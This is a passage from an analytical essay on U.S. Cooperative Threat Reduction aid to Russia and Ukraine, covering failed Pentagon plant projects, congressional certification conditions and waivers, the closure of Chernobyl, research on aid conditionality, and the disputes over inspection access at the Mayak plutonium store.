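By then the Pentagon had spent $85.4 million on the fuel plant and $10.1 million on the oxidiser plant, a total of $95.5 million. It had also spent at least $41.7 million on moving and storing the propellant, which helped to collect the fuel that Russia then sold. Guarding and maintaining the empty plant cost another $197,000 a month. In February 2003 the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved dismantling it for salvage. A few months earlier, officials had estimated that the valuable parts would sell for about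 $3 million.

The Inspector General's office traced the loss to three gaps in the agreements:

- **Delivery.** Russia had no duty to hand over the fuel. The agreement required it only to supply documents with specifications for the equipment and services that it wanted.
- **Access.** The Pentagon could not measure the stocks at the Ministry of Defence's tank farms. Officials in its policy office admitted that they had never asked for this right.
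- **Remedies.** The agreements set out no consequences if Russia failed to use what the Americans supplied.

The Pentagon had also signed with the wrong part of the Russian government, the space agency, which did not control the fuel. The agency's project manager told the auditors that the Pentagon should have had an agreement with the Ministry of Defence. He gave the ministry 75 per cent of the blame for the silence and his own agency 25 per cent, but the auditors did not ask the ministry for its side.

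Closing these gaps would probably have reduced the loss. An inspector at the tank farms would have had a good chance of noticing the fall in stocks, and if the Ministry of Defence had been asked to promise 30,000 tonnes, it might have had to disclose that it was also supplying another customer. Even without access to the tank farms, the Pentagon could have become suspicious sooner. The auditors worked out Russia's fuel use largely from a public website that lists space launches. They counted 102 launches of heptyl-fuelled rockets between 1995 and June 2002, which burned about 12,500 tonnes, and thought that engine tests could have doubled the figure. Such an estimate would have given the Pentagon reason to ask whether the tanks were emptying, though it would not have proved that they were.

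A duty to deliver would have been hard to enforce, because the Pentagon could probably have punished a breach only by withholding other aid, including aid for work it wanted done. A senior Pentagon official agreed that the agreements could include remedies but doubted that including them would be good policy.

It isn't clear that the Pentagon should have wanted the fuel. Full tanks had been an obstacle to scrapping missiles, and Russia removed that obstacle by using the fuel in launches and tests. Strict enforcement would have meant paying to convert fuel that already had a buyer. Most of all, the Pentagon needed to know early that Russia had changed its plan, so that it could stop building.

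Russia gave two explanations for not informing the Americans. In a May 2002 letter, the space agency's director responsible for missile technology wrote that the American plant should have opened by the end of 1997. He added that the situation kept changing, which made it hard to inform the Americans without harming plans to eliminate missiles. A month later he told the auditors that the delay had little effect on the decision to use the fuel for launches, which undercuts the first explanation.

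### The rocket motor plant

Solid-fuelled missiles have no tanks to drain, so their propellant is usually burned inside the motor. In 1997 the Pentagon planned an enclosed plant at Perm that would burn 17,494 tonnes of propellant and dispose of 916 motor cases by December 2002.

The Pentagon had two warnings before it awarded Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract in April. In January its own technical panel noted that environmental permits were a major risk, and that this was "a political rather than a technical issue". On 14 April a senior officer in Russia's Ministry of Defence wrote that people and officials in Perm would block the plant, and that the federal government would be unlikely to change their minds.

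Perm rejected the plant in December 1997 after a local vote. The Russian prime minister moved the project to Votkinsk, in the Udmurt Republic, a region with its own government. Protests began there too. A Russian institute finished the feasibility study in May 1999. Russian agencies then took more than two years to approve the study, while the American contractors kept designing the plant and preparing the site.

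| Stage | Pentagon spending |
|---|---|
| Until the feasibility study was complete, May 1999 | $17.5 million |
| While Russian agencies reviewed it, to July 2001 | $55.0 million |
| After approval, to April 2003 | $27.2 million |
| Total | $99.7 million |

In July 2002 the space agency promised the land by the end of September. In October it suggested ending the project, and in January 2003 it made this official. Udmurt officials said more than 80 per cent of the population opposed the plant. By then the site had an office building, a warehouse, two wells, a power line, a gas pipeline and four kilometres of gravel road.

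The Department of Defense Inspector General again blamed a vague agreement, which neither mentioned the plant nor made Russia responsible for the land. American officials could not show that they had ever asked Russia to provide the land. They did not list it as a risk in a project plan until April 2002, five years after the contract.

A firmer promise from Moscow might have achieved little. The head of the space agency wrote that Russian rules did not allow a decision on the land without the local government's agreement. The month before, his officials had claimed that Moscow could allocate the land over the region's objections, though it might take a long time. Officials in the Votkinsk district thought it would be "political suicide" for the city to ask Moscow to overrule the region. Better inspections would not have helped, because the protests were public and nobody was hiding anything.

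The Pentagon could, however, have controlled the pace of its own payments. The Inspector General calculated that it would have saved $82.2 million if it had bought the work in phases and stopped after the feasibility study until it had the land. But if the region had eventually agreed, the design work would have started years later, and the space agency was already complaining that the plant could not begin burning motors before 2007.

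### Who wasted the money

Some senior Russians complained that the Nunn-Lugar programme wasted money, and that the Americans' access to military secrets was unacceptable and even humiliating. In *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, blames Russia itself for much of the waste. He writes that several ministries, each with its own rules, shared responsibility for the same projects, so contractors faced extra travel costs and long waits for permits.

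Dvorkin contrasts this with Ukraine, where one deputy defence minister handled customs, access, contractors and money. A similar Russian proposal to put one body in charge of each project failed because every ministry had to approve it and none wanted to lose a source of funds. Dvorkin calls the Ukrainian process almost flawless, but he got his information from the deputy minister who ran it.

The fuel case supports him, since one Russian ministry sold the fuel while another agency waited for it. But some of the waste was the Americans' own fault. From 1998 to 2003, the Pentagon left empty several posts meant to oversee the programme's costs and schedules. Its policy office took over this oversight, though the office's director said his staff lacked the technical expertise.

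American officials, for their part, complained that Russia did not pay its share. In principle, a recipient that puts in its own money has a reason to prevent waste, but a donor that wants the result finds it hard to insist on the recipient's share once construction begins. The Pentagon limited its contribution to the Mayak store to half the estimated cost, or $275 million. Russia did not fund the other half, and by January 2003 the United States planned to spend $385 million on a smaller building, according to GAO. At a chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye, Russia was expected to pay $750 million for operations and infrastructure, but through 2001 it had provided $25 million.

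### The reforms and their limits

The Pentagon began to change its methods in 2000 and moved faster after the second failure. In July 2003 it filled the empty posts. It split each project into phases, usually development, execution and maintenance, and made one official responsible for deciding whether a project could enter the next. Managers had to state in advance the conditions for continuing or stopping a project. In 2003 the Pentagon used this power to drop a missile project in Ukraine during the development phase, because it thought the Ukrainians' preferred disposal method was too risky.

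It also began to put each side's obligations in writing. The two governments drew up a joint plan for each project and reviewed it twice a year, and either could halt the work if the other broke its commitments. The Pentagon stopped new construction at Shchuch'ye in March 2004 and resumed it in June, once Russia had dropped its demand for unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

GAO found in 2005 that management had improved. Of the 30 American officials it interviewed, 24 said the new system had helped. This is weak evidence, since they ran the programme. Firmer evidence was hard to get because the Pentagon had finished 77 projects and formally evaluated none of them afterwards.

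Another approach was to pay for results. Russia still had to destroy its solid rocket motors, and in 2003 the Pentagon was negotiating a fixed fee for each one Russia burned. The Pentagon already paid Russian companies for dismantling submarines as the work progressed. The Inspector General recommended considering this approach for other projects, partly because a national government may deal with local politics better than foreigners. The draft agreement made Russia responsible for land and permits. The United States still expected to spend up to $44.9 million on storage and on improving Russia's existing sites for burning motors.

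In the previous section's invented example, a project costing 50 was worth 60 to the donor and 30 to a recipient with an even chance of completing it unsupervised. Under payment by results, the donor pays the 50 only on completion, so it expects to gain 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 5 instead of losing 20. Whether the recipient accepts depends on why projects fail. If they fail because the recipient diverts the money, it now neither gains nor loses from a failure, so it expects 0.5 × 30 = 15 and will accept. If it spends the 50 honestly and the work goes wrong, it expects 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 50 = −10 and will refuse. Payment by results therefore protects well against misuse but poorly against technical failure. It also requires a recipient that can finance the work until the fee arrives, and a result that the donor can count, such as a burned motor.

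The donor still depended on the other government. In December 2003 the Department of Defense Inspector General warned that two larger projects had the same weaknesses as the failed ones. Russia might not fill the Mayak store, where inspection rights were also unsettled, and might withdraw the land for the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye. The Pentagon had already spent $576.7 million on the two projects. The Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon obtain every design approval for the Shchuch'ye plant before committing more than 40 per cent of the expected cost.

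GAO concluded that better management could limit the damage when a recipient changed its goals, refused access or withheld a permit, but could never eliminate the risk. Russia reorganised its government in early 2004, and for a time American officials did not know which agencies to deal with. The changes also affected the committee that cleared American aid through customs, and work at Shchuch'ye fell behind while equipment waited for the committee's approval.

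## Payment tied to policy conditions

Conditionality makes aid depend on the recipient's policy or conduct, which may have little to do with the project. American officials might have to stop signing contracts to scrap submarines, for example, because Russia had not answered questions about germ weapons. The Pentagon's controls on contractors, equipment and construction applied to the work itself, and could lead officials to stop building a fuel plant because there was no fuel for it to process.

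A donor saves money by halting a bad project, but if it halts a good one to punish the recipient for other conduct, it gives up safety it was buying for itself. In the invented example of the dangerous store, if the recipient's sovereignty cost is 30, the donor loses an expected gain of 4 by cancelling the deal, while the recipient loses only 2. A threat to cancel is therefore hard to believe unless the donor cares a great deal about the other conduct or someone else has removed its choice, as Congress tried to do by law.

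### Six commitments

Congress restated the Nunn-Lugar law's six conditions in 1993. In the version in the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction* (2004), a former Soviet state could receive no CTR aid in a fiscal year until the president had certified to Congress that it was "committed to":

1. investing substantially in destroying its weapons of mass destruction, if an agreement obliged it to destroy them;
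2. forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed;
3. not using parts or nuclear material from destroyed weapons in new ones;
4. helping the United States to verify the destruction that the programme paid for;
5. complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
6. observing internationally recognised human rights, including the protection of minorities.

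The conditions on investment, reused parts and verification resemble ordinary spending controls because they concern the weapons that the money was meant to destroy. Those on modernisation, arms control and human rights are broader and cover most of what a government does with its army and its citizens.

In January 1994 President Bill Clinton delegated the certification to the Secretary of State. He also barred the Secretary of Defense from using his CTR powers in any republic that the State Department had not yet certified, which gave the State Department a veto over the Defense Department's projects.

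The wording left a lot to judgement. The Congressional Research Service notes that being "committed to" a policy is a lower standard than following it, and that Congress never said how much investment was substantial or how much modernisation was too much. Over the years, some members tried to add stricter tests or new subjects, but Congress usually rejected proposals that looked certain to cut Russia off.

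The Clinton administration doubted that Russia was obeying the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but it certified Russia every year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration relied on President Yeltsin's verbal assurances that he would resolve the outstanding questions. George W. Bush's administration had the same information and refused to certify. Russian officials could not have learned from the law's text, or from nearly a decade of practice, what would be enough for certification.

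### The stoppage of 2002

The Clinton administration delivered its last certification on 20 January 2001, the day Clinton left office, and it was valid for one year. The Bush administration did not renew it when it expired. It informed key members of Congress of its decision in mid-March 2002 and the Russian government in early April, according to *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance* (Bleek, 2002).

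A State Department official gave Bleek several reasons. Russia had allowed little access to its military biological facilities, might still be able to make biological weapons, and had not agreed to high-level talks on the subject. People from the old offensive programme also held important defence posts. On chemical weapons, American officials doubted that Russia had declared everything and thought its plan for destroying its stocks was inadequate.

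Without the certificate, the departments of Defense, State and Agriculture could keep spending money already committed to contracts, but they could not commit any more. Few projects suffered at first, though the official told Bleek that the number was growing daily as contracts ran out. By the autumn, nearly a third of the Pentagon's CTR activities in Russia had suffered, according to Bellona (2002), an environmental group that follows Russian nuclear sites. The Energy Department's work on securing nuclear material continued as before because Congress had not attached the same requirement to it.

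Administration officials called the freeze temporary and said it would send Russia "a message", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2002). They wanted to press Russia without ending the programme, but the law gave them no way to do this. Several similar aid laws let the president waive certification for national security reasons, but Bellona notes that the CTR law did not. On 21 March, before it had told the Russians about its finding, the administration asked Congress for that power so that it could get around the finding.

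Senator Jesse Helms opposed continuing the programme as usual. He revived the 1991 objection that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons, in this case illegal ones. Lugar called the halt to new projects "a dangerous situation".

Russia's Foreign Ministry said the decision had "seriously perplexed" it. Its spokesman denied any breach, complained that the United States had offered no concrete facts, and said the two sides should settle such questions through the consultations the treaties already provided for. He also accused the United States of trying to distract attention from its own conduct, including its opposition to a compliance protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

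On 2 August 2002, Bush signed a law that gave him temporary authority to waive the policy conditions on threat reduction funding. He used it on 7 August, releasing more than $300 million (Boyd 2002, *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding*), but the authority expired with the fiscal year on 30 September. The programme then ran on leftover money while the House and the Senate argued about how long the next waiver should last. The Senate wanted it to be permanent, but they settled on three years (Kucia 2002, *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction*). The Pentagon could not spend the $416.7 million that Congress had voted for fiscal year 2003 until Bush signed a new waiver on 10 January 2003.

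To use the new authority, the president had to certify in writing that a waiver was important to national security. He also had to send Congress a report that described the conduct that prevented a normal certification, explained why the waiver mattered and set out a plan for changing the recipient's behaviour. With each waiver, the president therefore officially stated that the recipient had not met the conditions.

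The U.S. Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010) lists waivers for Russia for fiscal years 2003, 2004 and 2005, and for Uzbekistan for 2004 and 2005. So for three years after the stoppage, the Bush administration still could not certify Russia. Russia may have made smaller concessions in private, but the freeze did not bring the change that the law required. The paperwork also kept causing delays. Bush signed the 2004 waiver five weeks into the fiscal year and the 2005 waiver more than nine weeks in.

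Congress removed the time limit on the waiver in January 2006 and repealed the six conditions in August 2007. The Bush administration had defended combining conditions with waivers as a way to hold Russia to a high standard while keeping the option to pay. Some members of Congress thought that dismantling weapons should not depend on anything else. Others wanted the waiver kept narrow because they thought Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran and its military modernisation were more dangerous than the weapons CTR was destroying. This last position is at least consistent, since a donor that holds it would be willing to stop paying.

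### Extra conditions on the plant at Shchuch'ye

The depot at Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia, held about two million shells, rockets and missile warheads filled with nerve agent. The Pentagon planned to pay the full cost of a pilot plant to destroy them, which it estimated at $750 million. Russia could later expand the plant's capacity from 500 to 1,200 tonnes of agent a year.

Congress at first set conditions that the president could bypass. For fiscal years 1998 and 1999, he had to certify that Russia was making reasonable progress on a bilateral destruction agreement, that Russia and the United States had made substantial progress on compliance disputes, and that Russia had fully declared its chemical weapons. If he could not, he could instead certify that refusing to do the work might undermine American security.

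In April 1999 GAO questioned whether the plant would achieve its wider purpose. The depot held 5,600 of Russia's 32,000 tonnes of nerve agent, and four other depots held the rest. GAO doubted that Russia could or would spend the billions of dollars needed for plants at those four. It suggested that Congress might require the Pentagon to say who would pay for them, or to justify the project further. That October Congress barred new money for the plant.

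Congress lifted the outright ban in December 2001 and put six new conditions in its place, this time without the alternative certificate. The Secretary of Defense had to certify that:

- Russia had given information about the size of its stockpile that the United States judged full and accurate;
- Russia had shown a commitment to spend at least $25 million a year on destroying chemical weapons;
- Russia had a practical plan for destroying its nerve agents;
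- Russia had passed a law to destroy all of them at a single site;
- Russia had agreed to destroy or convert two former production plants, at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk;
- other countries had shown a commitment to pay for the infrastructure that the plant needed.

Several of these conditions address GAO's concern. A single site would make the American plant useful for the whole stockpile, and outside money would help to run it. The conditions are also more precise than the general CTR ones, so a friendly administration had less room to certify based on a promise. But Russia could not meet all of them on its own, because the last depended on other donors. The first required the United States to be confident in a Russian declaration that it had few means of checking.

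The waiver of August 2002 covered only the general conditions, so up to $50 million for Shchuch'ye stayed blocked. *U.S. Funds Released for Shchuch'ye* (Kucia, 2002) describes how Congress allowed the president in October to waive the special conditions as well. Bush waived them on 10 January 2003, the same day as the general waiver. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Releases Money to Destroy Russian Arms* reported that the project had received no funds for more than three years.

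| Money affected | Blocked from | Released | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CTR commitments, fiscal year 2002 | 20 January 2002 | 7 August 2002 | 199 days |
| CTR money for fiscal year 2003 | 1 October 2002 | 10 January 2003 | 101 days |
| New money for Shchuch'ye | 5 October 1999 | 10 January 2003 | 3 years and 3 months |

These are periods when the Pentagon could not use new money. Work stopped for less time, because contractors could still draw on older funds.

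The ban probably accounts for a good part of the plant's later three-year delay, though nobody has separated its effect from other causes. According to GAO, the Pentagon expected in 1999 that the plant would open in 2006. By 2006 it expected the plant to open in 2009, and the cost had risen from about $750 million to more than $1 billion. The delay is almost as long as the ban, but the project had already fallen 18 months behind before Congress acted, partly because Russia was slow to describe the weapons. The Pentagon attributed the later overruns to a variety of factors.

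Representative John Spratt, a Democrat who supported the work, said there was "nothing to be lost in destroying these stocks", whether or not Russia's declaration was complete. He was right about the shells at Shchuch'ye, because leaving them in their sheds did nothing to reduce the separate danger from any hidden stockpile elsewhere. Bush was still waiving the special conditions for 2007, and Congress repealed them along with the general ones.

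### Conditions on the hazard itself

In December 2002 Congress set a different sort of condition on US funding to replace three Russian reactors that were still making weapons-grade plutonium. The reactors also supplied heat and power to nearby towns, so Russia could not simply switch them off. The United States offered to pay for coal-fired plants to replace them. The Energy Department could not begin construction, or spend more than $100 million, until it had given Congress an agreement in which Russia committed to shutting the reactors. The agreement had to include a closing date for each reactor, a schedule of milestones, and rights of access and audit.

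Congress also allowed limited safety upgrades at the reactors, provided the work did not extend the reactors' lives. Donors at Kozloduy had relied on Bulgaria's promise to close its reactors, even though the upgrades there gave the country a reason to keep them running.

Russia closed the last of the three reactors in April 2010. The condition required what the money was paying for, and the replacement plants removed Russia's main reason for refusing. American officials could also see whether a reactor was running, which is much easier than judging whether a government is committed to human rights. This does not prove that Russia would have kept the reactors going without the condition, but both governments could carry out the bargain.

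### Closing Chernobyl

Western governments tried a similar exchange with Ukraine, on a larger scale and with looser terms. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, but the other three kept producing electricity. A turbine hall fire put reactor 2 out of use in 1991. Ukraine's parliament had meant to close the whole plant, but in October 1993 it voted to keep it running because the country was short of fuel and cash.

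On 20 December 1995, Ukraine signed a memorandum of understanding with the G7 and the European Commission in which it agreed to close Chernobyl by 2000. The donors promised to help assemble roughly $500 million in grants and $1.8 billion in loans for nuclear safety, energy projects and the social costs of closure. The memorandum was a political commitment that no court could enforce. Loans for new generating capacity also had to meet a least-cost test, which required the project to be the cheapest way to supply the electricity Ukraine needed.

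Ukraine wanted the loans mainly to finish two modern reactors, Khmelnitsky 2 and Rivne 4, which were about 80% complete. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), due to be one of the main lenders, asked a panel of experts under John Surrey of Sussex University to apply the test. In February 1997 the panel found that the reactors were not economic, largely because demand for electricity had collapsed with the Ukrainian economy. The EBRD later relied on more favourable studies, and the argument over the figures lasted years.

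Ukraine had already closed reactor 1 in November 1996. Its leaders regarded the two new reactors as agreed compensation for closure and warned several times that reactor 3 would stay open if the money did not come. The lenders regarded the least-cost test as part of the deal from the start. Both readings had some basis, because the memorandum set a firm date for closure but made the loans depend on later studies.

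Ukraine had leverage over the donors because the Chernobyl reactor was still running. When a government misses a condition for an ordinary loan, the lender can wait with little harm to itself. At Chernobyl, delay prolonged the risk to Ukraine's neighbours while Ukraine went on selling the electricity, and the donors could not end the danger by withholding their money. But Ukraine's leverage was limited because an accident would have hurt Ukraine most, the last reactor was old and needed expensive work, and the government wanted good relations with the European Union and credit from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

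In June 2000, during Clinton's visit to Kyiv, President Leonid Kuchma announced that the plant would close on 15 December. On 7 December the EBRD's board approved a loan of $215 million for the two reactors. On 13 December the European Commission approved $585 million from Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy body. Kuchma shut reactor 3 two days later. The timing suggests that the donors felt they had to approve some money before the closure date, even though many of their members disliked the project.

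Before paying out the money they had approved, the lenders wanted Ukraine to stay within an IMF programme, strengthen its nuclear regulator, bring the reactors up to Western safety standards and reform its electricity market so that customers paid prices that covered costs. Chernobyl had closed by then, so the lenders had less reason to hurry and Ukraine had less leverage over them.

In late November 2001, as the EBRD was about to take its final decision, Ukraine asked it to postpone. The prime minister, Anatoliy Kinakh, said his government could not accept the terms. Ukraine objected mainly to higher electricity prices and to the project's total cost of about $1.5 billion, which officials thought they could cut by using Russian and Ukrainian suppliers.

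Ukraine then finished the reactors largely with its own money, including the revenue and bonds of Energoatom, the state nuclear company. It connected Khmelnitsky 2 to the grid in August 2004 and Rivne 4 that October. In July the EBRD had agreed to lend $42 million for safety improvements to be made after start-up, and Euratom added $83 million. The total was less than a sixth of the $800 million the two had approved in 2000.

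The donors got the closure they had asked for, at most a year later than the most optimistic reading of the 1995 promise. But they lost most of their influence over how Ukraine completed the new reactors and over its electricity prices. A recipient with another source of money can accept part of a deal and reject the rest. Ukraine's refusal weakens its earlier claim that it could not finish the reactors without Western loans, though its economy had recovered considerably by 2001.

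### What studies of economic aid found

Two cases are too few to show how often conditions work. The largest body of evidence comes from structural adjustment loans, which the World Bank and the IMF made from the 1980s onward to governments that promised economic reforms, such as cutting deficits or removing price controls.

Killick, Gunatilaka and Marr (1998), in *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change*, compared 21 recipient countries. They treated the lender as a principal and the government as its agent, and concluded that the rewards and penalties were usually too weak to change what the government wanted to do. Governments carried out reforms they already favoured, delayed or diluted the others, and were seldom penalised for it. The cases show how this happened, but the study has no comparison group of similar countries without conditions, so it cannot measure the effect of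 the conditions.

In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000) used statistics on 220 World Bank reform programmes that the Bank's own evaluation department had rated as successes or failures. They asked whether the outcome depended on the country's politics or on things the Bank controlled, such as the staff time spent on preparation and supervision and the number of conditions it set.

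A few political facts, including whether voters had elected the government and how long it had been in power, correctly predicted whether a programme succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. This is only a modest improvement on always predicting success, which would have been right about two-thirds of the time because roughly a third of the programmes failed. More importantly, Dollar and Svensson examined the Bank's own efforts. Staff spend extra time on loans that are in trouble, which makes supervision look harmful in a simple comparison. After allowing for this, Dollar and Svensson found no relationship between the Bank's efforts and success, and programmes with more conditions did no better.

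Using data on about 200 adjustment programmes, Svensson found no link between how far a government had reformed and how much of the promised loan it received (*Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?*, 2003). If that is right, the earlier failures are weak evidence of what a strictly enforced condition would do, because governments had good reason to expect the money anyway.

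A later and more favourable study, Smets and Knack's *World Bank Lending and the Quality of Economic Policy* (2016), examined the combined effect of many loans over time instead of the outcome of each one. It found that the quality of a country's economic policy rose with the number of policy loans it had received, though by less with each further loan. The number of conditions showed a similar pattern, and beyond some point additional conditions may even have made policy worse. The Bank doesn't choose its borrowers at random, so part of the improvement may reflect a preference for governments that wanted to reform. Still, the result seriously challenges the view that conditional lending never changes policy, and it suggests that a programme can do some good even if it misses its targets.

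### Why donors pay after a condition is missed

In Svensson's explanation, a donor that has set money aside for a country finds it easier to pay than to withhold the money, even if the government fails to reform. The people the donor wanted to help are still poor, and withholding the money hurts them. The money also has no obvious better use, because the budget already assigns it to that country, and an aid official who returns it may get less next year. The government foresees that the donor will pay, so it has little reason to reform.

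He proposed that donors commit a sum to a group of countries and divide it later according to how well each has done. Paying a government that failed would then take money from one that succeeded, which would give the donor a reason to be strict. Comparing the countries would also help the donor tell a lack of effort from bad luck, such as a fall in world prices that hit the whole group.

Politics can have the same effect as budgets. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, re-examined evidence on aid and democracy in Africa from 1975 to 1997. He found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War. He argues that Western governments could not credibly threaten to abandon an ally while it could turn to the Soviet Union. Ukraine was in a similar position in 2001, when it could turn to Russia for suppliers and credit.

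### How far this applies to safety

Donors of safety assistance are probably more tempted to pay. A lender loses little by giving up on tax reform in a distant country, but if a donor stops paying to guard nuclear material, whoever steals it could still harm the donor. Svensson's remedy also works less well here, because moving Pentagon money from Russia to Kazakhstan as a reward for better conduct would have left the Russian weapons in place.

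Yet the United States did withhold money in 2002, and for longer at Shchuch'ye, contrary to what studies of the World Bank would suggest. The difference was that the officials who wanted the work done could not release the funds, and the members of Congress who could had other priorities. This made the threat credible but not effective, because the conditions required changes to secret military programmes that Russia valued far more than one year of American aid. The administration soon asked for permission to pay, despite having refused the certificate.

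Closing a reactor is easier to verify and harder to reverse than many economic reforms. A minister can raise a tariff again once the loan arrives. Inspectors can see that a reactor has shut down, and restarting it is slow and expensive after its owner has removed the fuel and let the equipment deteriorate. The results on adjustment lending therefore apply best to conditions on general policy, such as arms control compliance or electricity pricing. They apply less well to a payment for closing a named plant by a named date. Chernobyl and the plutonium reactors are more relevant to such payments, but two successes are too few to estimate a success rate.

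## Access to sites and the protection of secrets

An inspector can tell from outside whether a reactor is running, but she has to take measurements to find out what is in a sealed plutonium container. The measurements that would best satisfy a donor may also show her how the recipient builds its weapons.

The donor has good reason to ask for access, as the Pentagon learned when Russia used up the missile fuel meant for Krasnoyarsk. But a recipient that refuses is not only protecting its pride, since it may reasonably fear that letting foreigners in to make a site safer will make it less safe. An enemy could use the address of a warhead store to target it, a thief could use a plan of the guard posts, and anyone who knows the size of a plutonium stock can estimate how many weapons the country could make.

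### What the United States wanted to know about Mayak

After the Soviet collapse, Russian officials said that a shortage of secure storage for plutonium and highly enriched uranium might delay the dismantling of warheads. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, according to GAO's *Effort to Reduce Russian Arsenals May Cost More, Achieve Less Than Planned* (1999). The Pentagon nevertheless offered $15 million in 1992 to help design a storage facility at Mayak, a nuclear complex at Ozersk in the Urals, and $75 million in 1993 to help build it. By July 2003, the Pentagon had spent $303.6 million on the building and $69.2 million on containers.

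The finished store has 3,168 vertical shafts, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), a research website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig. It has room for 25,344 containers, or eight per shaft. The Pentagon had three aims for the contents of the containers.

| American aim | What Russia was willing to accept | Position in late 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| The material is safe from theft and accident | Regular inspections and access to the store's own records | Procedures agreed by August 1999, but no signed agreement |
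| The material never goes back into weapons | A pledge not to remove it, except in an emergency, before negotiating assurances | The same |
| The material came from dismantled weapons | Measurements showing that the plutonium was weapons-grade, plus written pledges about its origin | The United States had dropped this aim |

The origin of the plutonium mattered because plutonium from warheads would be evidence that Russia was dismantling them. Russia had far more plutonium than it planned to put in the store. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2009) estimates the stock at about 145 tonnes of weapons-grade material, give or take 30 per cent. If Russia filled the store from its other stocks, it could keep every warhead, and the United States would have paid for secure storage without achieving any disarmament.

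Instruments can determine the grade of plutonium from its isotopes. The Pentagon's test for weapons-grade plutonium was a ratio of no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. But weapons-grade plutonium may never have been in a weapon. The shape of a component would be stronger evidence that it came from one, but shape is a design secret. Russian negotiators refused to allow measurements of it and said that Russia would reshape every component before sending it to Mayak.

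The Russians told the Americans that the purpose was to keep sensitive information from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which more than 100 states without nuclear weapons belong. This argument was convenient for Russia but also defensible. Details of a warhead's design could help another country build one, so an inspection that revealed them would itself create a danger.

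The United States then asked to take its measurements at the plant that did the reshaping. Russia refused because the plant held secrets and because the United States was not paying for any work there. American negotiators had trouble answering the objection about payment because their own side had used the same principle. GAO reported in 1996 that when Russian officials had earlier asked for access to American stores in return, US officials replied that their rights at Mayak came from their funding and gave Russia no right to visit American sites. Pentagon officials now proposed to pay for preparing, packing and moving the plutonium as well, if they could measure it first. They estimated the cost at $223 million for 50 tonnes.

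Wider talks might have removed the complaint about one-sidedness by letting each country inspect the other's stocks of plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons, but they stopped in late 1995. Reciprocal visits would have improved Russia's standing more than they protected its secrets, because American inspectors would have learned just as much about Russian components whether or not Russians inspected American ones.

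### What the inspectors would have been able to catch

By February 1999 the negotiators had partly drafted an agreement. Under the draft, American monitors could visit six times a year and copy data from the sensors that identified and scanned each container on arrival. Once a year they could choose up to 120 shafts at random, compare the containers' tags with the store's records, and scan one container from each shaft to determine its contents.

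A random sample of that size would probably detect a large removal but could easily miss a small one. If someone emptied 18 of the 3,168 shafts, the chance that a year's sample would miss all of them is about (1 − 120/3,168)¹⁸, or one-half. Russia later mentioned storing 25 tonnes in 6,250 containers, or 4 kilograms in each, so 18 full shafts would hold about 580 kilograms. That is enough for roughly 70 weapons, based on GAO's estimate of the plutonium needed for one. Detecting smaller removals would have depended on the sensors and the controls at the doors, both of which Russian staff operated.

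Russia was also reluctant to explain how it would guard the building. This made it harder for the Pentagon to judge Russian requests for safety equipment, some of which looked excessive. In 1998 the Pentagon refused to pay about $76 million for items that included a garage, a car wash and a bus station.

### How the matter ended

In 1996, with the storage facility under construction and no agreement on access, GAO warned that the Pentagon might eventually have to either cut its support after spending tens of millions of dollars or give way on inspection. A senior Pentagon policy official disagreed, as he thought the details could wait without harming the project and that even a half-built facility would help secure Russian material if Russia finished it alone.

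Congress tried to secure transparency by blocking the 1998 money until the two countries had an agreement "incorporating the principle of transparency". In August 1999 the Secretary of Defense reported that they had one. The detailed protocol was supposedly close to completion, but the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that it was still unfinished in November 2003. Congress had required agreement only on the principle, which Russia had conceded years before.

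The negotiators held 17 rounds of talks between October 1997 and July 2003. During that time the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, stopped seeking proof that the plutonium came from weapons and instead sought proof that it was weapons-grade, which Russia had already offered by early 1999. The United States thus gave up evidence that weapons had been dismantled but kept its chance of protecting the material.

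The Pentagon did no better when it tried to learn how much material Russia would store. In August 2002 officials of the atomic energy ministry agreed verbally to store 34 tonnes of plutonium. The following January they said they could not promise any amount without the rest of the government, and that the agreement did not need amending because the building was already 90 per cent complete. In June 2003 the Deputy Secretary of Defense threatened to suspend aid to the ministry. The minister replied on 1 July that the agreement's title already showed what the store was for. He planned to put in 25 tonnes of plutonium, which would fill a quarter of the space, and no uranium, since Russia was converting its surplus uranium into reactor fuel to sell to the United States.

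Bellona reported in December 2004 that the planned quantities were themselves a closely guarded secret because they gave clues to what Russia could build. It added that the minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, was free to cut the quantities because the two governments had never signed an agreement on the form of the store.

Construction ended in December 2003, and the store then stood empty for two and a half years. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Excess plutonium problems* (2005) recommended that the United States give up its access rights, write off the cost and leave the building to Russia, as the only way to get the plutonium properly stored. Russia began loading on 11 July 2006. Accounts differ about whether the two governments had settled their dispute by then. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces thought at the time that the Americans might have given up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an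 American non-profit organisation, states in *Mayak Production Association* that the governments resolved their disagreements on transparency, access and liability before loading began. An informal understanding might fit both accounts.

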